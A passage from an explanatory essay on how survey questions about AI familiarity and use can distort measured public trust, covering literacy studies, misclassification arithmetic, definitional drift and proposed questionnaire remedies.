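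Careless answers are another possible problem. A person who clicks at random will get few test questions right and average 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for AI use in Study 3 was only about 1.8, so a random clicker would look like a heavy user of AI who knows little about it. Tully and colleagues screened out some careless participants with simple questions, such as what 12 minus 4 is. In Study 2, 42% failed a trickier check, but the result remained significant when they were excluded. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole relationship, though it may have made it look stronger than it is.

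### Does AI seem magical?

Tully and colleagues explain their results by comparing AI to a magic trick, which is less impressive to someone who knows how it works. When AI writes a poem or tells a joke, people who know little about it may feel that it must have emotions or a sense of humour. They find this magical, feel awe and want to use AI. People who know that the system is matching patterns feel less awe.

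To test this, the researchers asked how far people agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower literacy scores agreed more. But in Study 4, this sense of magic accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10-point change per correct answer, so most of the relationship must have some other cause. In Study 5, the relationship was much smaller, and magic and awe together could account for all of it. Neither study shows that a sense of magic makes people want AI, because people who already enjoy using AI may be more inclined to call it magical.

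Study 7 is a better test because the researchers randomly assigned people to different tasks. Half rated ten tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The others rated ten tasks that don't, from the same fields, such as checking the outlet's facts and sources. People with lower AI literacy were more favourable to AI for the first kind of task and less favourable for the second. The explanation based on magic predicts only that the relationship will weaken for the second kind, but it reversed. Magic may not be the reason, though, because someone who knows AI well might think that software is better at checking sources than at having opinions.

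In Study 5, people with lower literacy scores thought AI was less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. In a follow-up to Study 6, they also thought it less ethical to use AI for the tasks. Being more receptive to AI is therefore not the same as trusting it more. People who knew more about AI saw it as more trustworthy. Their greater optimism fits Pew's quiz, in which high scorers were less concerned about AI.

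### Several kinds of familiarity in one survey

In an August 2023 survey, researchers used several of these measures on the same 1,506 US adults, which makes the measures easier to compare. They began with the definition of AI that Zhang and Dafoe had used in 2018. Then they asked people how much they knew about AI, how much experience they had with it, and whether they had ever generated text or images with a tool such as ChatGPT or DALL-E. They also asked each person recognition questions about five products from a list of 14.

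The study measured trust by asking people how capable AI was of performing tasks in education, healthcare and the creative arts, and whether it would serve the interests of the students, patients or audiences (termed "benevolence"). The tasks ranged from grading homework to talking with patients in therapy.

People who did better on the recognition questions thought AI slightly more capable in all three fields, but they were no more likely to think it benevolent. A difference of one standard deviation in recognition scores went with a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations in perceived ability. Self-rated knowledge had a stronger link with perceived ability, at 0.26 in healthcare and 0.17 in the other two fields. This could be because knowledgeable people can tell what AI is able to do, or because people enthusiastic about AI overrate their knowledge.

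The exception was education, where people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable or more experienced were less likely to believe that AI would serve students' interests, although they still thought it more capable. Perhaps they were more aware of students handing in chatbot-written essays.

Hands-on use had only small effects. People who had tried generative AI thought it slightly more capable in healthcare and education (0.07 in each) and slightly more benevolent in healthcare (0.08). These figures are from the first year of ChatGPT, when 40% of the sample had used such a tool. The "ever used" category also combines people who tried a tool once with people who use one all day.

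### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The table sets out what each team meant by familiarity and what it was related to.

| Research | What "familiarity" meant | Definition of AI given? | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and colleagues | Reported use (3 points) and a quiz (2 points) | None published | Support for autonomous technologies | Positive, except for weapons |
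| Kahn and colleagues | Exposure, a quiz, and experience, including use of products recognised as AI | None published | Following wrong advice from AI | No clear link |
| Survey of 1,506 adults | Recognition questions | Yes | Perceived ability | Positive |
| Survey of 1,506 adults | Recognition questions | Yes | Perceived benevolence | No clear link |
| Survey of 1,506 adults | Having used generative AI | Yes | Perceived ability | Slightly positive, except in the arts |
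| Tully and colleagues, Studies 2–7 | A literacy test | None published, though Study 2 explained generative AI | Use of AI or preference for it | Negative, except for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities |
| Tully and colleagues, Study 5 | A literacy test | None published | Perceived capability | Positive |

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare similar measures. The positive results in *Adopting AI* came from reported use, while Tully and colleagues tested knowledge. When Horowitz and colleagues looked at knowledge alone, they found no clear link with support for AI, except for weapons, where people who knew more were less supportive. When Tully and colleagues asked whether AI is capable, as in the survey of 1,506 adults, people who knew more gave more favourable answers. People can believe that AI is good at a task, such as writing a wedding speech, and still prefer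 that a person do it.

The choice of tasks probably matters too. Driving a car and defending a network against hackers don't obviously need a sense of humour or personal beliefs, so they resemble the tasks in Study 7 for which people with higher literacy were more favourable to AI. Weapons were the one case in which higher quiz scores went with significantly less support, perhaps because deciding whom to kill seems to need human judgement. This is a guess, because nobody asked the respondents in 2020 which qualities they thought each task needed.

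In Study 3, reported use of AI fell as literacy rose. If the same was true of the Americans surveyed in 2020, Horowitz and colleagues added together two negatively correlated measures. A respondent who used AI at home and at work but got both quiz questions wrong would score two points for familiarity. So would a computer scientist who answered both questions correctly and avoided AI, although the two might have very different attitudes to AI.

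Besides the different measures, timing may help explain why the results differ. The surveys in *Adopting AI* came before ChatGPT, and the work by Tully and colleagues came after it, so "using AI" may have meant choosing a film in one and writing an essay in the other. The relationship between knowledge and enthusiasm may also have changed in those years. To find out what explains the difference, researchers would have to give the same people both the questions about use and the literacy test, and ask about the same tasks.

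None of these researchers changed how familiar anyone was with AI, so they can't tell us what would happen if people learned more about it. Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to educate the public might make AI less appealing, but they only compared people who already knew different amounts about it.

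## How familiarity questions can mislead about trust, and how to ask better

To find out whether people who use AI trust it more, a pollster can ask respondents whether they use AI and whether they trust it, then compare those who say they use it with those who say they don't. But many people who use AI, like the woman with the map app, say they never do, so they are counted as non-users. Both groups then contain a mix of real users and real non-users, and the difference in trust between them is usually smaller than the difference between real users and real non-users.

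### How much of the gap survives

Let P be the share of self-described users who really are users, and N the share of self-described non-users who really are non-users. Suppose that trust averages U among real users and V among real non-users. Self-described users then average P × U + (1 − P) × V, and self-described non-users average (1 − N) × U + N × V. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

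observed gap = (P + N − 1) × (U − V)

The last bracket is the true gap. If P and N are both 1, the measured gap equals the true gap. If both are 0.8, the measured gap is 60% of the true gap. If they add up to 1, people's answers carry no information about whether they use AI, and the measured gap is zero.

Farahat (2026) traces this result to Aigner (1973) in *Who Is the Regression About?*. The result holds only if the errors are unrelated to trust. That means that among users, those who say "no" trust AI as much, on average, as those who say "yes", and the same is true among non-users.

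In Gallup's 2024 survey of Americans, 99% had used a product on its list of AI-enabled products, but 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product. The table applies the formula to 100 people, first with the 36% and then with the 64% that some journalists reported, assuming that the one real non-user answers correctly.

| | 36 say they use AI | 64 say they use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real users among self-described users | 36 of 36 | 64 of 64 |
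| Real non-users among self-described non-users | 1 of 64 | 1 of 36 |
| P + N − 1 | 1/64 | 1/36 |
| Share of the true gap that survives | 1.6% | 2.8% |

With the correct figure of 36%, a true gap of 20 points would show up as 0.3 points. Even if every real user trusted AI and no real non-user did, the observed gap would be 1.6 points. The margin of error for comparing groups of this size is about 3 points, so Gallup could not have detected even that gap. The exact share of the true gap that shows up is uncertain because 99% is a rounded figure, but it can't be much above 2%. If the one non-user in every 100 people had wrongly said "yes", P + N − 1 would be −1/36, and the observed gap would be tiny and in the wrong direction.

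Suppose that a pollster with these proportions finds that self-described users are 5 points more trusting. For the formula to give that result, the true gap would have to be 320 points, which is impossible, so the 5 points must come from something else. Of the 64 people who say they don't use AI, 63 do, so the pollster has mostly compared users who say "yes" with users who say "no". The first group may be more aware of where companies use AI, be better educated, or think of ChatGPT when they hear "AI" while the second group thinks of robots. The gap may be real and worth explaining, but it is almost no evidence of the effect of using AI.

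These results depend on which products Gallup counts as AI. If a pollster cares only about chatbots, the same answers could be fairly accurate. Suppose 30 of the 100 people use chatbots, and all 30 are among the 36 who say they use AI. Then P is 30/36 and N is 1, so the measured gap is 83% of the true gap.

### When the errors are related to trust

Errors unrelated to trust usually shrink a gap, but errors related to trust can create or reverse one, as two invented examples show. In both, 80 of 100 people use AI products and 40 of them say so, while all 20 non-users answer correctly. P is 1 and N is 1/3, so by the formula the measured gap should be a third of the true gap.

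| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Real users who trust AI | 40 of 80 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Real non-users who trust AI | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| True gap | 0 points | +20 points |
| Gap expected from the formula | 0 points | +7 points |
| Self-described users who trust AI | 28 of 40 (70%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Self-described non-users who trust AI | 22 of 60 (37%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
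| Observed gap | +33 points | −27 points |

In Example A, 28 of the 40 users who trust AI say they use it, compared with 12 of the 40 who don't trust it. Perhaps people who like AI are more willing to call themselves users. In Example B, 16 of the 48 users who trust AI say they use it, compared with 24 of the 32 who don't trust it. This could happen if people stop noticing software that works well and think of it as AI only when it annoys them.

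Farahat shows how to calculate the part of the observed gap that the formula misses. When no non-user says "yes", this part equals the difference in trust between users who say "yes" and users who say "no", multiplied by m + (1 − m)(1 − N), where m is the share of users who say "no". In Example A, the difference in trust is 40 points and the multiplier is 0.83, which gives the 33 points. With Gallup's figures, the multiplier would be 0.99, so the observed gap would include nearly all of any such difference in trust.

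Farahat found errors of this kind in data on pay. A language model had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It rarely labelled an office job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The jobs it missed paid about 8% more than the remote jobs it identified. Remote jobs therefore appeared to pay about 9% more than other jobs, compared with 15% after correction. More data would not have helped, because the model would have kept missing the same kinds of job.

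Someone who checked only the postings labelled "remote" would have concluded that the labels were very accurate. A pollster could make the same mistake by following up only the people who say they use AI. In Gallup's survey, nearly all of them would turn out to be right, and the pollster would miss the people who use AI but said "no".

Asking about use and trust in the same questionnaire adds another risk, because the errors in a person's two answers can be linked. For instance, a respondent who tends to agree with whatever a pollster asks will say both that she uses AI and that she trusts it. A few hundred people like her could make users seem more trusting than non-users even if use and trust were unrelated. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, a review of research on harmful exposures, lists such linked errors as an exception to the rule that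 random-looking errors shrink an effect.

### Attitudes that shape the definition

Researchers often treat familiarity as a possible cause of trust, but trust may also affect what people call AI. Suppose the woman with the map app dislikes chatbots and has come to use "AI" for technology she dislikes, so she calls her map app "just an app". She tells a pollster that she doesn't use AI and doesn't trust it, and both answers follow from the same attitude. From answers like hers, a researcher might conclude that people distrust AI because they haven't tried it.

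Adjusting for age and education wouldn't solve this problem, because people of the same age and education can differ in attitude. Interviewing the same people several times would help show whether their definitions or their attitudes changed first. Nobody appears to have measured how common the problem is. The study in which more trusting Americans wrote more positive definitions of AI could reflect it, but there are other possible explanations.

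### Scales that mix hearing, knowing and using

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked US adults which statements best described their experience with AI. It was a select-all question with seven options, numbered from 0 to 6:

- 0: has never heard of AI
- 1: has heard about it in the news or from friends or family
- 2: closely follows AI news
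- 3: has tried current models such as ChatGPT or Midjourney
- 4: uses such models extensively
- 5: has some formal education or work experience relating to AI
- 6: has extensive experience in AI research or development

The numbers may only be codes for the data file, but researchers could easily use them as a scale. Three invented respondents show what could go wrong.

| Respondent | Options ticked | Highest number | Boxes ticked |
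|---|---|---|---|
| Took a course on AI, has never tried a chatbot | 1, 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Uses ChatGPT all day | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Follows AI news, tried a chatbot once | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |

If familiarity is scored by the highest-numbered answer a person ticks, the person who has never tried a chatbot counts as the most familiar with AI. If it is scored by the number of boxes ticked, the person who tried one once comes first and the heaviest user comes last. Both scores could be related to trust, but neither would show whether studying AI, using it or reading about it mattered. This is one way studies of familiarity can reach opposite conclusions, as the earlier ones did.

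The question also came with a broad definition of AI, close to Zhang and Dafoe's. A spam filter might count as AI under this definition, but the answer options about use include only chatbots and image generators. The woman with the map app could therefore recognise her app as AI and still have no way to report using it. The survey separately asked how often people used generative AI, which is a better measure because it covers one kind of experience and one kind of AI.

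Even a question about a single experience can measure something other than that experience. *UnexpectedParrots (2026)* describes asking computer-simulated respondents how often in the past 30 days they had encountered false information made with AI. Those who were very familiar with AI tended to answer "often" and those who weren't at all familiar "not sure", although none of them could confirm that AI had made what they saw. Simulated answers aren't evidence about the public, but real people could plausibly report their confidence in spotting AI in the same way.

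### Leaving out people who don't know AI

Some researchers avoid confused answers by surveying only people who have heard of AI. For *Nteasee*, Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025) had a polling firm question 672 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa about AI in healthcare. Respondents had to have finished high school, be able to read complex technical English "very well" and be at least somewhat familiar with the term "AI". Between 74% and 78% said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI.

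Asiedu and colleagues wanted well-informed answers, and the screening probably gave them some. But they describe the respondents as the "general population" and contrast their high trust with the more critical views of experts. About 70% of the respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and 57% were under 30. If half of all adults would have passed the screening, and only 40% of the rest would trust such an intervention, trust among all adults would be about 58% instead of 76%. Both assumptions are invented, and trust among the people screened out could just as well be higher.

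Researchers can also exclude people from the analysis after the interview. The World Values Survey, which compares opinions across countries, has a question on AI with separate answers for "don't know" and for not having heard of AI. *Conditional Values (2026)* mainly compares favourable with unfavourable opinions, leaving out people who gave neither. It points out that someone who answers "don't know" may have heard of AI, and that a country with no "not heard" answers may have used a different questionnaire or translation. A high share of favourable opinions could therefore mean that people in a country like AI, or that sceptics there were more likely than supporters to answer "don't know".

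This can affect trends too. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* leaves "I don't know" answers out of its numerical analyses. If people who would have been unsure in 2022 had formed an opinion by 2023, the 2023 average would include a group that the 2022 average left out. Average acceptance could then fall even if nobody who already had an opinion changed it.

### A change in what people picture

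Reported trust in AI can change simply because people think of different products when asked about it. Suppose 70% of people would trust everyday software such as map apps, 30% would trust chatbots, and neither figure changes. In the first year, 60% of respondents think of everyday software when asked about AI and the rest think of chatbots, so overall trust is 54%. A few years later, only 30% think of everyday software, and overall trust is 42%. A newspaper would report a 12-point fall in trust, although trust in each kind of product had stayed the same.

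The people who say they use AI can also change between surveys. A man who said in 2022 that he used AI, because he had Siri in mind, might say in 2026 that he doesn't, because he now thinks of chatbots and has never tried one. If a pollster compares users with non-users in both years, each group may then contain different kinds of people in 2026 than it did in 2022.

One American survey allows a partial check on whether this happened. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports how people in 2021 and 2023 rated AI's ability to think analytically, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rose from 62.7 to 67.1. In another survey in 2023, people were asked the same question about large language models, and the average was 57.7. If more people had simply begun to think of language models when they heard "AI", the general rating should have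 fallen. So a shift towards language models probably doesn't explain the rise, unless people rate ChatGPT more highly than they rate "large language models".

### Better questions and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to name the application. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a British survey that asked about eight specific uses of AI, six of them repeated from an earlier survey to allow comparison. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that the survey focused on specific uses because people's views vary with the application.

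However, people don't know all applications equally well. In that survey, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but far fewer had heard of AI being used in decisions about welfare benefits (Say, 2025, *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*). When people who hadn't heard of this use give an opinion on it, they are giving a first reaction to the pollster's description. A list of eight uses also can't show how much people trust AI in general, since a different eight would give a different average.

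Naming the application also doesn't guarantee accurate answers about use. *The efficiency-gain illusion (2026)* compared how people said they would do various tasks with how they then did them. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. These were predictions. People may be better at remembering what they did last week than at predicting what they will do, but they may also forget small uses like this one.

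Asking respondents what they pictured is an easier remedy, because it takes only one extra question. If the pollster in the last example had done this in both years, she could have weighted the later answers back to the earlier mix of 60% everyday software and 40% chatbots. Trust would have come out at 54% in both years, and she would have known that only what people pictured had changed. The method is harder to apply to real data, because some people picture several things or nothing, somebody has to sort thousands of typed answers, and people who think of chatbots may differ from the rest in other ways.

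The position of the question matters too. If it comes before the trust question, it may fix people's attention on a single product. If it comes after, they may use their answer to justify their trust rating, as in Second Raven's interviews. A pollster can randomize the order and check whether it makes a difference.

To separate recognition from use, researchers can ask about both for each product, as Kahn and colleagues did, but score the answers separately. The questions about use should come first and not mention AI. Researchers can then compare users who recognise the AI in a product with users who don't, to see how trust varies with recognition alone. This approach doubles the number of questions and still requires an answer key that specialists might dispute.

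Rewording the question won't fix a comparison between users and non-users if almost everyone is a user. One percent of Gallup's sample is about 40 people, too few for a reliable estimate. For such common products, it makes more sense to ask how often people use them or how much they rely on them.

Researchers who have already collected yes/no answers can follow up a random sample from both groups to find out which products they use and what they meant. A quicker correction, dividing the observed gap by P + N − 1, is wrong if the errors are related to the outcome, as Farahat points out. In Example A, it would turn a false gap of 33 points into one of 100.

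Randomising the primer, so that only some respondents see a definition of AI, would show how much the definition changes the answers. Most of the surveys that used a primer could not measure this. But comparing two groups gives a less precise estimate. In a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole group and about 6 for the difference between two halves, so a primer that changed trust by 4 points would probably go undetected.

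Pollsters who want to track trends have good reason to keep the old wording, even if it is flawed. Anthis and colleagues avoided naming systems such as GPT-3 that people might soon forget, and they repeated the same questions and definitions two years later. The share of Americans who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%, and a change of wording can't explain the rise. But the meaning of the same words can change, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys.

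Dreksler and colleagues, in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, see value in regular surveys with a core of consistent questions and extra modules that change with events. When a core question has to change, the pollster can give a random half of the sample the old wording for one more round. Pew did not do this when it dropped its description of AI in 2026.

Pollsters can find some problems before a survey starts by asking a few people to explain how they understand the questions, as Gallup did for its World Poll. This seems to be rare. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers based on public surveys about AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage.

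A short questionnaire could combine several of these remedies. It would begin with the old, broad question about trust in AI, so that no earlier question could influence the answer, and then ask what people had pictured. Next it would ask which products they had used that week and how much they trusted two or three of them. The recognition questions would come last, because they suggest that ordinary products may use AI.

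### Is it a mistake to ask about "AI"?

Some researchers would say a broad question works well as it is. Anthis and colleagues gave respondents simple definitions but left many terms open, and they regard people's differing interpretations as "a part of the public opinion we hope to measure". Politicians promise to regulate "AI" and companies advertise it, usually without defining it, so voters and customers react to whatever they think the word means. Pollsters will get clearer answers if they ask about "software that learns from data", but hardly anyone faces that question outside a survey. Pollsters also ask about "crime" and "the economy", which are no better defined.

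The broad question about trust in "AI" is useful for predicting how people will react to the word. If 60% of Americans distrust "AI", a company should be cautious about printing it on a box, whatever those people are picturing. But a government can't tell from that distrust whether people want limits on chatbots, facial recognition or the software that checks their card payments for fraud.

The defence also doesn't cover "Do you use AI?" when researchers treat the answer as a fact about behaviour, because people like the woman with the map app can use the word "AI" consistently and still be misclassified.
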